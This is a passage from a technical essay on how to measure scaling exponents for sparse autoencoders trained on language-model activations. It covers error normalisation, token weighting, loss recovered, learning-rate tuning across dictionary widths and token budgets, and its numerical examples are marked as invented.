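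Raw error is misleading for comparing layers or subject models. If two layers have the same FVU but the vectors in one are ten times as long, its raw error is a hundred times as large. This difference doesn't reflect the quality of the autoencoders. Raw errors from two papers are also not comparable if the papers scaled their activations differently, or if one summed the error over coordinates and the other averaged it.

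Explained variance (EV) needs more care in a fit, because it rises towards a ceiling as the error falls towards its floor. Koriagin and colleagues fit it as a ceiling minus power-law terms, which is equivalent to fitting FVU with a floor, and their ceiling of 0.760 corresponds to a floor of 0.240. The slope of EV itself on logarithmic axes doesn't measure how fast the error falls. At their largest budget, EV rises with an apparent exponent of only 0.05 between the narrowest and widest dictionaries, half the exponent for FVU.

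### When the averaging changes the exponent

Dividing by a constant is harmless, but Zaher and colleagues divide each token's squared error by that token's own squared length and average the ratios. Write r for the relative error ‖x − x̂‖²/‖x‖² on one token. The per-token measure is the plain average of r. A pooled measure, which adds up all the errors before dividing, can also be written as an average of r, but with weights:

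$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|_2^2} \;=\; \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\|x\|_2^2\; r\big]}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|_2^2}.$$

Long vectors count for more in the pooled measure, in proportion to their squared length.

Suppose 1 percent of tokens have a squared norm of 100 and a relative error of 0.01, while the rest have a squared norm of 1 and a relative error of 0.30. The high-norm tokens supply about half of the total squared norm. The pooled error is (0.01 + 0.297)/1.99, or 0.154, while the per-token mean for the same autoencoder and tokens is 0.297, almost twice as large.

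The exponent also changes if the two groups of tokens improve at different rates. Suppose a dictionary one sixteenth as wide had relative errors of 0.20 on the long tokens and 0.36 on the others:

| | Long tokens | Other tokens | Pooled error | Per-token mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width n | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.280 | 0.358 |
| Width 16n | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.154 | 0.297 |
| Apparent exponent | 1.08 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

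The pooled exponent is three times the per-token one, mostly because the wider dictionary learned to reconstruct one token in a hundred. The two exponents would agree if the relative error fell by the same proportion on every token. They would also agree if all tokens had the same true exponent but different floors, as long as the researchers included a floor in the fit. A straight-line fit has no floor term, so it would give two different slopes because the floor makes up a different share of each average.

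Very short vectors cause the opposite problem, since dividing by a tiny squared norm can produce a very large ratio. Zaher and colleagues found that these outliers dominated the plain average, so they dropped the lowest and highest 5 percent of the ratios for each autoencoder and averaged the rest, which brought the result close to the median. They computed L0 on the same tokens, so each error still has a matching sparsity. In the invented example, trimming would remove all the long tokens and give 0.30.

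To test this choice, they repeated their analysis with the median, the geometric mean and the cosine distance, which measures the angle between an activation and its reconstruction and ignores their lengths. The relation they report between a layer's geometry and its exponent hardly changed, except with the untrimmed mean. This is good evidence that their result isn't due to outliers, but every alternative they list gives tokens equal weight, so the check doesn't show what exponents a pooled FVU would have given. Cosine distance also doesn't detect shrinkage, a known fault of L1 penalties. An autoencoder that reconstructs every activation in the right direction but at 80 percent of its length has a cosine distance of zero and a relative error of 0.04.

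The attention and MLP blocks in Gemma 2 rescale each vector before using it, so its original length doesn't affect their output. This is a reason to weight every token equally when averaging the error. A reason to use the pooled error instead is that an autoencoder trained with one scaling constant was trained to minimise it. Zaher and colleagues measured a different error from the one that Lieberum and colleagues had trained their autoencoders to minimise. When researchers scale every vector to length 1 before training, as Gao and colleagues and Koriagin and colleagues do, the pooled and per-token errors are the same.

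Token weighting matters when comparing exponents between papers. Zaher and colleagues note that their exponent for Gemma 2, measured five sixths of the way through the network, is within about 0.03 of the 0.181 that Gao and colleagues' law gives for GPT-4 at the same relative depth and an L0 of 50. They attribute the remaining gap to the lack of a floor in their own fit and to the use of TopK for GPT-4. But the two groups also weighted tokens differently in training. In the invented example, weighting changed the exponent by much more than 0.03, so the agreement could be partly luck.

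### The mean vector in the denominator

Zaher and colleagues' denominator differs from FVU in another way, because it measures each vector's length from zero and not from the mean activation. For a pooled measure, the effect is easy to work out. The mean squared norm is the variance plus the squared length of the mean vector:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|_2^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|x-\mu\|_2^2 + \|\mu\|_2^2 .$$

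Suppose the variance at a site is 1 and the mean vector has a squared length of 4. An autoencoder with an FVU of 0.30 then has an uncentred error of 0.30/5, or 0.06. An autoencoder with no active latents could output the mean through its learned offset. Its uncentred error would be 0.20, which looks low, but its FVU would be 1. For a given FVU, the uncentred error gets smaller as the mean vector gets larger.

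At one site, the pooled version of this mistake only multiplies the curve by a constant, which changes the level and the floor but not the exponent. Zaher and colleagues compare fitted floors between layers and find that the more strongly curved layers have higher ones. They fitted those floors using the uncentred measure, so differences in the mean vector between layers would affect the ordering. Their cosine distance wouldn't reveal this, because it also measures angles from zero. Repeating the comparison with FVU would show whether the ordering still holds.

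A denominator can also be nearly uncentred by accident. Code that computes one variance over all tokens and coordinates subtracts a single number instead of the mean vector. If that vector has large positive entries in some coordinates and large negative ones in others, most of its contribution stays in the denominator.

### Very long vectors at the start of a context

The activation vector of the first token in a context often has a much larger norm than those of later tokens. If the first token is always the same marker, its activation is also always the same, because no earlier tokens affect it, and a single latent can reconstruct it.

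Suppose that marker has a squared norm of 1,000, the autoencoder reproduces it exactly, and all other tokens have a squared norm of 1, a mean of zero and an FVU of 0.30. How much the marker distorts the results then depends on the length of the contexts:

| | 64-token contexts | 1,024-token contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of total squared norm from the marker | 94% | 49% |
| FVU over all tokens | 0.018 | 0.152 |
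| FVU without the marker | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Factor by which the marker shrinks other tokens, when scaling to a mean squared norm | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| The same factor, when scaling to a mean norm | 1.5 | 1.03 |

The last two rows concern training. Long vectors inflate the average that sets the scaling constant, so all other vectors are scaled smaller than intended and face a stricter sparsity penalty. Anthropic's convention, which averages norms, is much less sensitive to this than the convention of Lieberum and colleagues, which averages squared norms. If every vector were scaled to unit length, the marker would count the same as any other token and would lower the average relative error only from 0.30 to 0.295, even in 64-token contexts.

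Lieberum and colleagues kept beginning-of-text, end-of-text and padding tokens from distorting their scaling constant by excluding them from both training and evaluation. For the autoencoders trained on instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, they also excluded the fixed tokens that introduce a user's message, because these have much larger norms and are identical in every document. Excluding such tokens seems best under any scaling. Researchers who keep them should report the error with and without them.

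Ordinary tokens near the start are easier to reconstruct too. Lieberum and colleagues plotted error against position in the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, excluding the special markers. The error rose quickly from near zero over the first few tokens. It was almost flat after about 100 tokens for attention outputs, and levelled off more gradually for the residual stream. For MLP outputs it peaked at around the tenth token and then declined slightly. They evaluated on sequences of 1,024 tokens, whereas Gao and colleagues used contexts of 64 tokens, in which a larger share of the positions are early and easy. This is another reason not to compare the error levels in the two papers. The exponents are probably safer to compare, because the curves had a similar shape at other widths.

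### Different sites reach different levels

Suppose researchers do all of this consistently. The error at a given width and sparsity still differs between sites. Koriagin and colleagues trained BatchTopK autoencoders on three layers of Llama-3.1 8B, with the same scaling, 32,000 latents, k = 32 and a budget of 1.28 billion tokens. The best explained variance for each layer, reached once additional unique activations stopped helping, was:

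| Layer | Explained variance | FVU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.713 | 0.287 |
| 15 | 0.681 | 0.319 |
| 25 | 0.697 | 0.303 |

Doubling the dictionary at layer 15 raised its explained variance to 0.703, and doubling it again raised it to 0.720. Layer 15 would therefore need between two and four times as many latents as layer 5 to reach the same explained variance. Someone who plotted the 32,000-latent run from layer 5 and the 64,000-latent run from layer 15 on one curve would conclude that widening the dictionary increased the error.

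These are single training runs, and Koriagin and colleagues give no error bars. But Zaher and colleagues see a similar pattern across the 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. The error rises through the early layers, peaks near the middle, dips, and rises sharply again at the end. The pattern was the same at every sparsity they examined and on two collections of text. Exponents also differ between layers, but measuring them requires several widths per layer.

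Explained variance depends on the text about as much as on the layer. Koriagin and colleagues also trained and tested autoencoders on mathematical writing and on Python code, at layer 15 with a budget of 640 million tokens. Explained variance was 0.667 for mathematics and 0.716 for Python, against 0.680 for ordinary web text. The fitted ceiling doesn't carry over to other setups either. Their ceiling for layer 15 of Llama was 0.760, but an autoencoder that, unlike theirs, used TopK and was trained on a small Qwen3 model reached 0.796.

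FVU could differ between sites because some activations have more structure to capture, because k = 32 suits some sites better than others, or because wide dictionaries are harder to train at some sites. FVU removes differences in overall size and in the mean vector, but it doesn't show which of these explanations is right. The absolute error at one site is therefore a poor target for another, though researchers can still measure how fast the error falls within each site.

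### Loss recovered and why it saturates

All the measures so far treat every direction in activation space alike, though the subject model may depend on some much more than others. To find out how much an error affects the model's predictions, researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction while the model runs and measure the increase in its next-token cross-entropy loss, called the delta loss.

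Many papers turn this into a percentage by comparing it with the damage from setting the activation to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\ell_{\text{zero}} - \ell_{\text{reconstruction}}}{\ell_{\text{zero}} - \ell_{\text{original}}} .$$

This score is almost always high in the residual stream. Setting the whole stream to zero removes everything the earlier layers computed, which raises the model's loss so much that almost any reconstruction is far better. Gao and colleagues report a score of 98.2 percent for their largest autoencoder, which has 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4's activations. Yet with that autoencoder in place, GPT-4 predicts text only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

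The score compresses large differences in delta loss into a few percentage points. For a hypothetical model with a normal loss of 2.0 and a loss of 12.0 when the residual stream is set to zero, a score of 98.2 percent means a delta loss of 0.18. Halving the delta loss would be a major improvement, but it would raise the score only to 99.1 percent. An autoencoder with a delta loss of 0.5 would still score 95 percent.

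The score's shortfall from 100 percent still contains the information, because it equals the delta loss divided by a constant. At a single site, a power law fitted to the shortfall therefore has the same exponent as one fitted to the delta loss. On the MLP of Anthropic's one-layer transformer, raising the penalty coefficient from 2 to 10 lowered the score only from 98.3 to 91.4 percent, but the shortfall grew fivefold, slightly more than the reconstruction error did.

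The constant differs between sites, so percentages from different sites aren't comparable. Setting one MLP's output to zero usually raises the loss far less than setting the residual stream to zero. If it raised the loss by only 0.5 in the invented model, a score of 98.2 percent for the MLP would mean a delta loss of 0.009, a twentieth of the figure for the residual stream.

Lieberum and colleagues use delta loss as their main measure. In Gemma 2, they found roughly the same FVU for attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, but consistently higher delta loss for the residual stream. They suggest this is because one block's output is a small part of the stream, so even a large relative error in it changes little of what later layers receive. McDougall and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 3. Errors of the same size can also have different effects within a single site.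 Zaher and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoder errors raised the loss several times as much as random errors of the same size, by an amount that varied between layers.

Delta loss can follow its own scaling law. Gao and colleagues found that it was a clean power law of the reconstruction error when they held sparsity fixed and varied only the width. If delta loss grows as the error to the power p, its apparent exponent for width is p times that of the error, so the two exponents need not match. The relation did not hold when they changed k after training, so converting error to delta loss is only valid for autoencoders used at the sparsity they were trained for.

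Some autoencoders don't belong on an error curve. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a few of theirs to reduce the change in the subject model's predictions as well as the squared error, rescaling the prediction term during training so that the balance didn't depend on either term's units. Such an autoencoder may be more useful than one trained on squared error alone, but its FVU is no longer the lowest its width allows, so it would look like a failure on a plot of error against width.

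## Tuning the learning rate at every width

After fixing the sparsity and the error measure, researchers still have to choose a learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the autoencoder's weights. A rate that is too high makes the weights overshoot and may cause training to diverge, while a rate that is too low makes training much slower, and it can stop well short of the error the dictionary could reach. The best rate depends on the width, so training autoencoders of different widths at the same rate raises the error more at some widths than at others, which distorts the fitted exponent.

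### Why the best rate changes with width

Most groups train autoencoders with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. Each weight therefore moves by roughly the learning rate at every step, however small its gradient. In an ordinary dense network, a unit adds up n weighted inputs. If all n weights shift in the same useful direction, the unit's output changes by about n times the learning rate, so doubling n means halving the rate to keep the change the same. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) describes how, with standard initialisation and one shared rate, the size of the updates relative to the weights usually changes with width, and the best rate has to be found again at each new scale.

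This argument doesn't fit a sparse autoencoder well, because each reconstruction sums only k latents, whatever the width. But width does affect how many examples each latent learns from. In a dictionary of n latents, the average latent is active on a fraction k/n of tokens. With k = 32 and a batch of 131,072 tokens, it gets 64 examples per step in a dictionary of 65,536 latents, and one example every four steps in a dictionary of 16 million. The noise-to-signal ratio of its gradient grows as √n, and noisier gradients usually require smaller steps. This is only a plausible explanation for why wide dictionaries need lower learning rates.

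### What Gao and colleagues measured

Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders to convergence at six widths, from 2,048 to 65,536 latents, with seven learning rates at each width. They found that the largest rate that converges scales as 1/√n, where n is the number of latents, so it falls by a factor of 5.7 over that range. They also found that the best rate for the converged curve, L(N), is about a quarter of the best rate for the compute-optimal curve, L(C).

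The exponent of 0.5 is a rough estimate. If neighbouring learning rates in the sweep differ by a factor of two, the largest rate at which training converges changes by only two or three grid steps between the narrowest and widest dictionaries. An error of one step at either end would change the exponent to 0.3 or 0.7. Extrapolating from 65,536 latents to 16 million, the width of their largest autoencoder, would then give a learning rate that is off by a factor of three.

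The 1/√n rule also describes a limit, and the best learning rate may lie below it. If the best rate is the same fraction of the limit at every width, it also scales as 1/√n. But if it is half the limit at 2,048 latents and a tenth of the limit at 65,536, it falls almost as fast as 1/n.

For their large runs, Gao and colleagues extrapolated the best learning rate from sweeps at small scales. An appendix shows power laws for the best learning rate, the error and the number of training tokens for GPT-2 small and GPT-4, averaged over values of k. They warn that the individual fits are noisy, especially for GPT-4, because the sweeps were coarse and the number of tokens needed depends on the learning rate. In the slowest series in their figure, that number ranged from 2.0 to 7.9 billion across the seven learning rates.

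### One rate for the whole series

An example with assumed numbers shows what a badly tuned series looks like. Suppose the best achievable error L* falls as n^(−0.16) with no floor, the best rate r* falls as 1/√n, and any other rate r raises the error by a fraction that grows with the distance from r*:

$$L(n,r) = L^*(n)\left[1 + 0.02\,\Big(\ln\frac{r}{r^*(n)}\Big)^2\right].$$

The researchers tune the rate at the smallest width and keep it up to 64 times that width.

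| Width, relative to the smallest | Rate used ÷ best rate | Best error | Measured error | Excess | Slope since the previous width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0 | |
| 4 | 2 | 0.320 | 0.324 | 1.0% | 0.153 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.257 | 0.267 | 3.8% | 0.140 |
| 64 | 8 | 0.206 | 0.223 | 8.6% | 0.127 |

The apparent exponent between the first and last widths is 0.140 instead of 0.160. The curve also flattens as width increases, as it would if it were approaching a floor. A least-squares fit of a power law with a floor gives a floor of 0.095 and an exponent of 0.21. The true floor is zero, and the error of well-tuned autoencoders would fall below the fitted floor at about 8,000 times the smallest width. The quality of the fit doesn't reveal the mistake, because the fitted curve is within 0.0002 of all four measured errors.

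Tuning the rate at a different width doesn't help much. If the researchers tune at width n₀ and keep that rate, the logarithm of the error gains a term of about 0.005·(ln(n/n₀))². Changing n₀ tilts this parabola but leaves its curvature the same, so the false floor remains:

| Width at which the rate was tuned | Apparent exponent | Fitted floor | Exponent fitted with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
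| Smallest | 0.140 | 0.095 | 0.21 |
| 8 times the smallest | 0.160 | 0.080 | 0.22 |
| 64 times the smallest | 0.180 | 0.065 | 0.23 |
| Every width separately | 0.160 | 0 | 0.16 |

Tuning in the middle of the range gives the right straight-line exponent, but only because the excess errors at the two ends are equal.

How much this matters depends on the assumed value of 0.02, which a real sweep would measure. If the value were 0.005, the widest autoencoder's error would be 2.2 percent too high and the apparent exponent would be 0.155.

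If researchers trained a converged series at the best learning rate for L(C), the rate would be about four times too high at every width. In this example, that adds 3.8 percent to every error but doesn't change the exponent. The exponent would be wrong if they tuned the narrow autoencoders on full-length runs but tuned the wide ones on short runs to save compute.

### Two sweeps at Anthropic

In Anthropic's April 2024 scaling study on the four-layer transformer, Jack Lindsey and four colleagues fixed the learning rate, batch size and the rest of the training procedure, and varied only the number of latents and training steps. They said that tuning the learning rate jointly with width and steps might change the scaling trends, though they expected many of the qualitative trends to hold more widely. They also asked readers to treat the work as preliminary.

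A fixed learning rate can also change which autoencoders lie on the compute-optimal curve. If the rate is too high for wide dictionaries, their errors rise, and the lowest error at each compute budget shifts toward a narrower dictionary trained for longer. The fitted rule for how width should grow with compute then depends on the learning rate as well as the activations.

A month later, Templeton and colleagues published a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, which all five researchers also worked on. This study did tune the learning rate, but in a second stage. They first repeated the sweep over width and steps at a fixed learning rate. Loss fell approximately as a power law in compute, and the best width grew somewhat faster with compute than the best number of steps. They then swept the learning rate at the best combination of width and steps for each of several compute budgets. The best learning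 rate also fell approximately as a power law in compute, and they extrapolated this trend to narrow the search for the final autoencoders. For each of these, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, they kept the learning rate with the lowest loss.

This is a sensible way to plan a large run. The narrow sweep at full size guards against a poor extrapolation, and the team needed only a good learning rate for each of three autoencoders. It is weaker evidence about scaling, because the published power law for the loss comes from the fixed-rate runs. The team also used those runs to choose the combinations of width and steps at which it tuned the rate. Tuning width, steps and learning rate together might have favoured other combinations.

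Templeton and colleagues' trend for the learning rate can't be turned into a rule for width either, because width and training length both grew with compute. Gao and colleagues' factor of four suggests that longer training lowers the best rate even at a fixed width. If the best rate depended only on width, as 1/√n, and width grew slightly faster than the square root of compute, the rate would fall slightly faster than C^(−1/4), but Templeton and colleagues give no exponent to compare with this. Their trend also describes the whole training loss, not the error at a fixed sparsity, and most latents in the widest autoencoder were dead by the end of training.

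### How tuning changed an exponent for language models

Language-model researchers have corrected a scaling exponent partly because of how the learning rate was set. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows as the 0.88 power of compute, then adjusted the exponent to 0.73. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues put it at 0.50. With a hundred times the compute, the best model would be 58 times as large under an exponent of 0.88, but only 10 times as large under 0.50.

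Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the first result and then corrected one choice at a time. They trained models of 5 million to 901 million parameters on two text datasets, in more than 900 runs. Each row of the table keeps the corrections from the rows above it, except that the last row returns to a constant learning rate.

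| Change | Exponent on RefinedWeb | Exponent on OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 setup | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Count the last layer's computation | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Decay the learning rate to suit each budget | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size, learning rate and Adam for each size | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises to its full value. The 2020 setup used a warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. For small models, this was at least as long as the best training run, so they needed extra tokens to complete it. The fixed batch size was also a poor fit for small models, which trained for only a few hundred steps.

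The runs with the corrected warmup and the fully tuned runs both had almost no decay, so comparing them gives the cleanest estimate of tuning's effect. Tuning lowered the exponent by about 0.1.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) instead attributes much of the historical gap to the 2020 study's use of small models and its exclusion of embedding parameters from the count. When Pearce and Song simulated the 2022 study under those conditions, they got exponents close to the 2020 ones. Porian and colleagues also found that counting mattered, so the two accounts overlap, and it is unclear how much of the original disagreement came from tuning. But the drop of 0.1 doesn't depend on the answer, because it comes from a direct experiment.

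The exponents in the table describe the best model size. The closest equivalent for autoencoders is the rule for how width should grow with compute, which both Anthropic studies measured at a fixed learning rate. Porian and colleagues also found that the shorter warmup and the tuning lowered the loss a lot for small models but only marginally for large ones. Without those corrections, the loss curve would have been too steep, as in the invented series when the learning rate was tuned at the largest width.

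### Batch size, decay and Adam

The best learning rate usually changes with the batch size, so a trend measured at one batch size may not hold at another, and a rate shouldn't be copied without its batch size. Anthropic's default learning rate was 0.00005 in its April 2024 recipe, with batches of 2,048 or 4,096, and 0.0002 in its January 2025 recipe, with batches of 32,768. The activation function and sparsity penalty also changed, so comparing the two defaults doesn't isolate the effect of batch size. In both recipes, the default is a starting point, and the learning rate varies according to scaling laws.

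Gao and colleagues kept the learning rate constant during training. They tried several decay schedules, but none consistently reduced the number of tokens needed for convergence. Anthropic lowers the rate linearly to zero over the last 20 percent of training. Either choice can give a usable curve if every point follows the same schedule, but L(C) takes more compute to measure with decay. At a constant rate, one long run can supply points at many compute budgets. With decay, a run completes its schedule only at its final budget, so each point needs its own run. Porian and colleagues estimate that this roughly doubled the compute they used. Anthropic's recipes also raise the sparsity penalty gradually, over the first 5 percent of training in 2024 and over all of training in 2025. An intermediate checkpoint from the 2025 recipe therefore has the wrong penalty as well as the wrong learning rate.

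Adam's β₂ setting controls how many past steps go into the estimate of each gradient's usual size. Porian and colleagues started with β₂ = 0.95 and got poor results with small batches, whose gradients are noisy. They found clear trends in the best learning rate and batch size only after adding 0.99 and 0.999 to the sweep. Anthropic uses 0.999 for autoencoders, as do Gao and colleagues, who saw no major benefit from tuning it.

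Another setting, ε, is a small constant that Adam adds to the denominator to prevent division by zero. Latents in a wide dictionary fire rarely, so their gradients can be tiny when averaged over the batch. If ε is large compared with these gradients, the weights move less than the learning rate implies, and the effect is stronger in wider dictionaries. Gao and colleagues used 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ in many experiments, a sixteenth of the common default, and went lower for some of their largest runs.

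"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" kept a running average of the weights, which made slightly higher learning rates tolerable. Its GPT-4 runs needed gradient clipping to prevent instability at high rates, but its GPT-2 small runs didn't use it, so the learning-rate trends for the two models come from slightly different training recipes.

### Rules for transferring a rate

Maximal-update parametrization, or μP, is a set of rules for scaling initial weights and learning rates with a network's width. *Sparse maximal update parameterization* (2024) explains that the rules aim to keep the typical sizes of activations, gradients and updates constant as the network gets wider. Researchers could then tune a small network and use the same base rate at every width. With Adam, the rules divide the rate for hidden layers by the width. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) provides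 a theoretical basis for reusing the base rate across widths in linear networks.

The method has worked fairly well elsewhere. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) tested it at four widths from 128 to 1,024 and found that using the narrowest model's best rate at the other widths raised loss by at most 0.8 percent over their own best rates. An excess of that size at the end of an eightfold range would change an apparent exponent by only 0.004. *LpWM* (2026), a study of sparse representations in world models, adopted μP because a single learning rate could have confounded its comparisons between widths, and reports that rates usually transferred. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) is less encouraging for converged curves, citing evidence that transfer works mainly early in training unless weight decay is adjusted too.

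No published work seems to test μTransfer on sparse autoencoders. *Applying μTransfer to Scale Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), an unfinished blog post, derives rules for a JumpReLU autoencoder but reports no training runs. When the dictionary becomes m times as wide, the rules divide the reconstruction by m, along with the initial variance and learning rate of most parameters.

There are good reasons to test these rules before relying on them. The derivation for the decoder assumes that the number of latents contributing to the reconstruction grows with width. This is reasonable for an untrained JumpReLU autoencoder, where a large share of latents fire, but not for a series with fixed k. The rules also lower the learning rate in proportion to 1/n, whereas Gao and colleagues' limit falls as 1/√n. In the invented example, scaling the rate as 1/n would leave the widest autoencoder with a rate eight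 times too low and an error 8.6 percent too high. Keeping the rate fixed across widths would produce the same excess error.

### Running the sweep

Until someone tests a transfer rule on autoencoders, it is safer to measure how the best learning rate changes with width. Researchers should sweep the learning rate at three or more widths, spread over as much of the series as their compute allows. Each sweep needs the same batch size, schedule, sparsity and stopping rule as the final runs. The stopping rule is easy to neglect because short sweeps use less compute, but such sweeps tend to select rates that are too high for runs trained to convergence. With a sparsity penalty, the learning rate may also change L0, so researchers should compare rates at matched L0.

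At each width, the sweep has to include rates both above and below the best one that give worse results. If the best rate tested is at the edge of the range, the true optimum may lie outside it, so the sweep needs a wider range. The optimum can also move out of the range when the width changes. For two of their baseline designs, Gao and colleagues tried three rates that spanned a factor of four. Under a 1/√n rule, the best rate would change by that same factor when the width changed by a factor of 16.

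A parabola through the best rate and its two neighbours gives a finer estimate than the grid. If neighbouring rates differ by a factor g, and the errors are E₋ at the lower rate, E₀ at the best rate r₀ and E₊ at the higher one, the estimated optimum is

$$r^* = r_0\,g^{\delta}, \qquad \delta = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{E_- - E_+}{E_- - 2E_0 + E_+}.$$

For example, errors of 0.310, 0.300 and 0.304 at rates of 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0004 give δ = 0.21 and a best rate of about 0.00023. The same parabola shows how quickly the error rises away from the best rate, which was assumed to be 0.02 in the earlier example. With that value, a grid that doubles the rate at each step is fine enough, since the nearest tested rate is within a factor of √2 of the best and raises the error by at most 0.24 percent.

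The next step is to fit a straight line to log r* against log n, leaving the slope free instead of assuming one half. The line gives a learning rate for every width in the series. The same line may be a reasonable first guess for other activation sites in the same subject model, because Gao and colleagues found that the best rate varied by less than a factor of two across sites in GPT-2 small. However, they report this only for the rate, not for its slope against width.

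The last step is to check the predicted learning rate at the largest width that compute allows, by training with that rate, half of it and double it. Similarly, Porian and colleagues fitted their trends to models of up to 108 million parameters, ran another sweep at 220 million, and checked the prescribed settings on their largest model.

Tuning at the narrower widths takes less compute than the check at the widest. Suppose the widths are 1, 4, 16 and 64 times the smallest, and training length grows as n^0.6, as Gao and colleagues found for GPT-2 small. Training with seven learning rates at each of the three narrower widths then takes about 85 percent as much compute as one run at the widest. The check adds two more runs at the widest width.

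If half or double the predicted learning rate works better at the largest width, researchers should refit the trend with that point included and retrain any autoencoder whose predicted rate changes substantially. They can judge which changes are substantial by their effect on the fitted exponent. If poor tuning raises the error by a fraction p at one end of the series and not at all at the other, the apparent exponent shifts by ln(1 + p)/ln R, where R is the ratio of the largest width to the smallest. To keep the shift below 0.01, the excess error can be no more than about 4 percent over a 64-fold range of widths and 1.4 percent over a fourfold range, so series that cover a narrow range need the most careful tuning.

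## Training long enough on enough distinct activations

Even when each width has a suitable learning rate, training every autoencoder on the same number of tokens leaves the widest ones furthest from convergence. This inflates their errors the most, so the fitted curve is too flat.

Wide dictionaries learn slowly because each token trains only the latents that are active on it. The average latent is active on a fraction k/n of tokens, so doubling the width n halves the number of examples it learns from in a run of the same length. The extra latents in a wider dictionary probably represent rarer features, so they would get fewer examples than average.

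### How the required budget grows

Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders until the error was within a small tolerance of its final value. The number of tokens this took grew as about n^0.6 for GPT-2 small and n^0.65 for GPT-4. For an autoencoder 64 times as wide, those exponents imply:

| | GPT-2 small | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens to convergence | 12 times as many | 15 times as many |
| Training compute | 776 times as much | 955 times as much |
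| Tokens per latent | 19% as many | 23% as many |

If the GPT-4 exponent were wrong by 0.1 in either direction, the number of tokens would be between 10 and 23 times as large. An error of that size is plausible because the learning-rate sweeps behind these fits were coarse.

Gao and colleagues point out that the trend must break at some width, because if the token budget keeps growing more slowly than the width, the number of tokens that each latent learns from approaches zero. They add that an exponent very slightly below 1 could hold indefinitely, since with their starting weights an infinitely wide TopK autoencoder would reconstruct perfectly before any training. They expect this to have little effect at realistic widths.

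The average latent still has plenty of training examples. Gao and colleagues trained their largest autoencoder, with 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens. At k = 32, the average latent would get about 80,000 examples, but a latent that fires once in 10 million tokens would get only 4,000. Rare latents would run short of examples first, so token budgets extrapolated far beyond the measured widths may be too small.

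The number of training tokens needed also depends on the activation site. In GPT-2 small, autoencoders trained on earlier layers needed noticeably more tokens, so a number that is enough for a later layer may be too few for an earlier one.

Some published series train wider dictionaries on more tokens, but the increase is smaller than these exponents suggest. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 billion tokens for about 16,000 latents, 16 billion for 1 million latents, and 8 billion for the widths in between. The widest dictionaries therefore got 4 times as many tokens as the narrowest, whereas the GPT-4 exponent implies about 15 times as many, or 60 billion.

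That doesn't prove they were undertrained, because 4 billion tokens may have been more than the narrowest dictionaries needed. If those had converged after 1 billion, 16 billion would have been enough for the widest. Whether they were undertrained matters for the exponents that Zaher and colleagues fitted to these autoencoders. At most layers of the 9B model, they had only two widths, 16,000 and 128,000 latents, and the wider dictionary was trained on twice as many tokens, while the GPT-4 exponent suggests 3.9 times as many. Only longer training runs could show how much this lowered the exponents.

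### The same dictionaries at three budgets

Koriagin and colleagues measured the effect of the token budget directly, using their BatchTopK autoencoders with k = 32 on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B. For each of the twelve combinations of width and token budget, they trained eight autoencoders on different numbers of distinct activations, from 1/128 of the budget to all of it, for 96 runs in total. When a run had used all its distinct activations, they repeated them until it reached the full budget.

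The following table converts the best explained variance at each width and budget to FVU. The FVU values and exponents are calculated here from the published results.

| | 128 million tokens | 640 million tokens | 1.28 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| FVU, 16k latents | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.347 |
| FVU, 32k latents | 0.339 | 0.320 | 0.319 |
| FVU, 64k latents | 0.335 | 0.301 | 0.297 |
| FVU, 128k latents | 0.327 | 0.289 | 0.280 |
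| Apparent exponent, 16k to 128k | 0.047 | 0.089 | 0.103 |
| Apparent exponent, 16k to 32k | 0.090 | 0.122 | 0.121 |
| Apparent exponent, 64k to 128k | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.083 |

The exponent across the full range of dictionary widths more than doubles between the smallest token budget and the largest. The exponent between the two narrowest dictionaries hardly changes after 640 million tokens. The exponent between the two widest rises by half when the budget goes from 640 million to 1.28 billion tokens, and there is no sign that it has stopped rising.

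The training budget also affects the fitted floor. Fitting a power law plus a constant floor to the four widths puts the floor at about 0.27 for 640 million tokens and 0.22 for 1.28 billion. With four points and three fitted constants, neither number is reliable, but a change this large shows that part of the floor at 640 million tokens came from stopping training early.

Koriagin and colleagues used one peak learning rate, 0.0003, at every width. If the best rate falls as 1/√n, it changes by a factor of 2.8 over this range, so part of the shortfall at some widths may come from the learning rate instead of the budget. They also trained each autoencoder only once. A random error of 0.001 in one explained variance would shift the exponent by less than 0.002 over the whole range and by about 0.005 over the last doubling, which is too little to explain a rise from 0.047 to 0.103.

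The widest dictionary was still improving at 1.28 billion tokens, so the results do not show that this is enough. Koriagin and colleagues did not train for longer, so the point at which it would stop improving is unknown.

### Too little training or too few distinct activations

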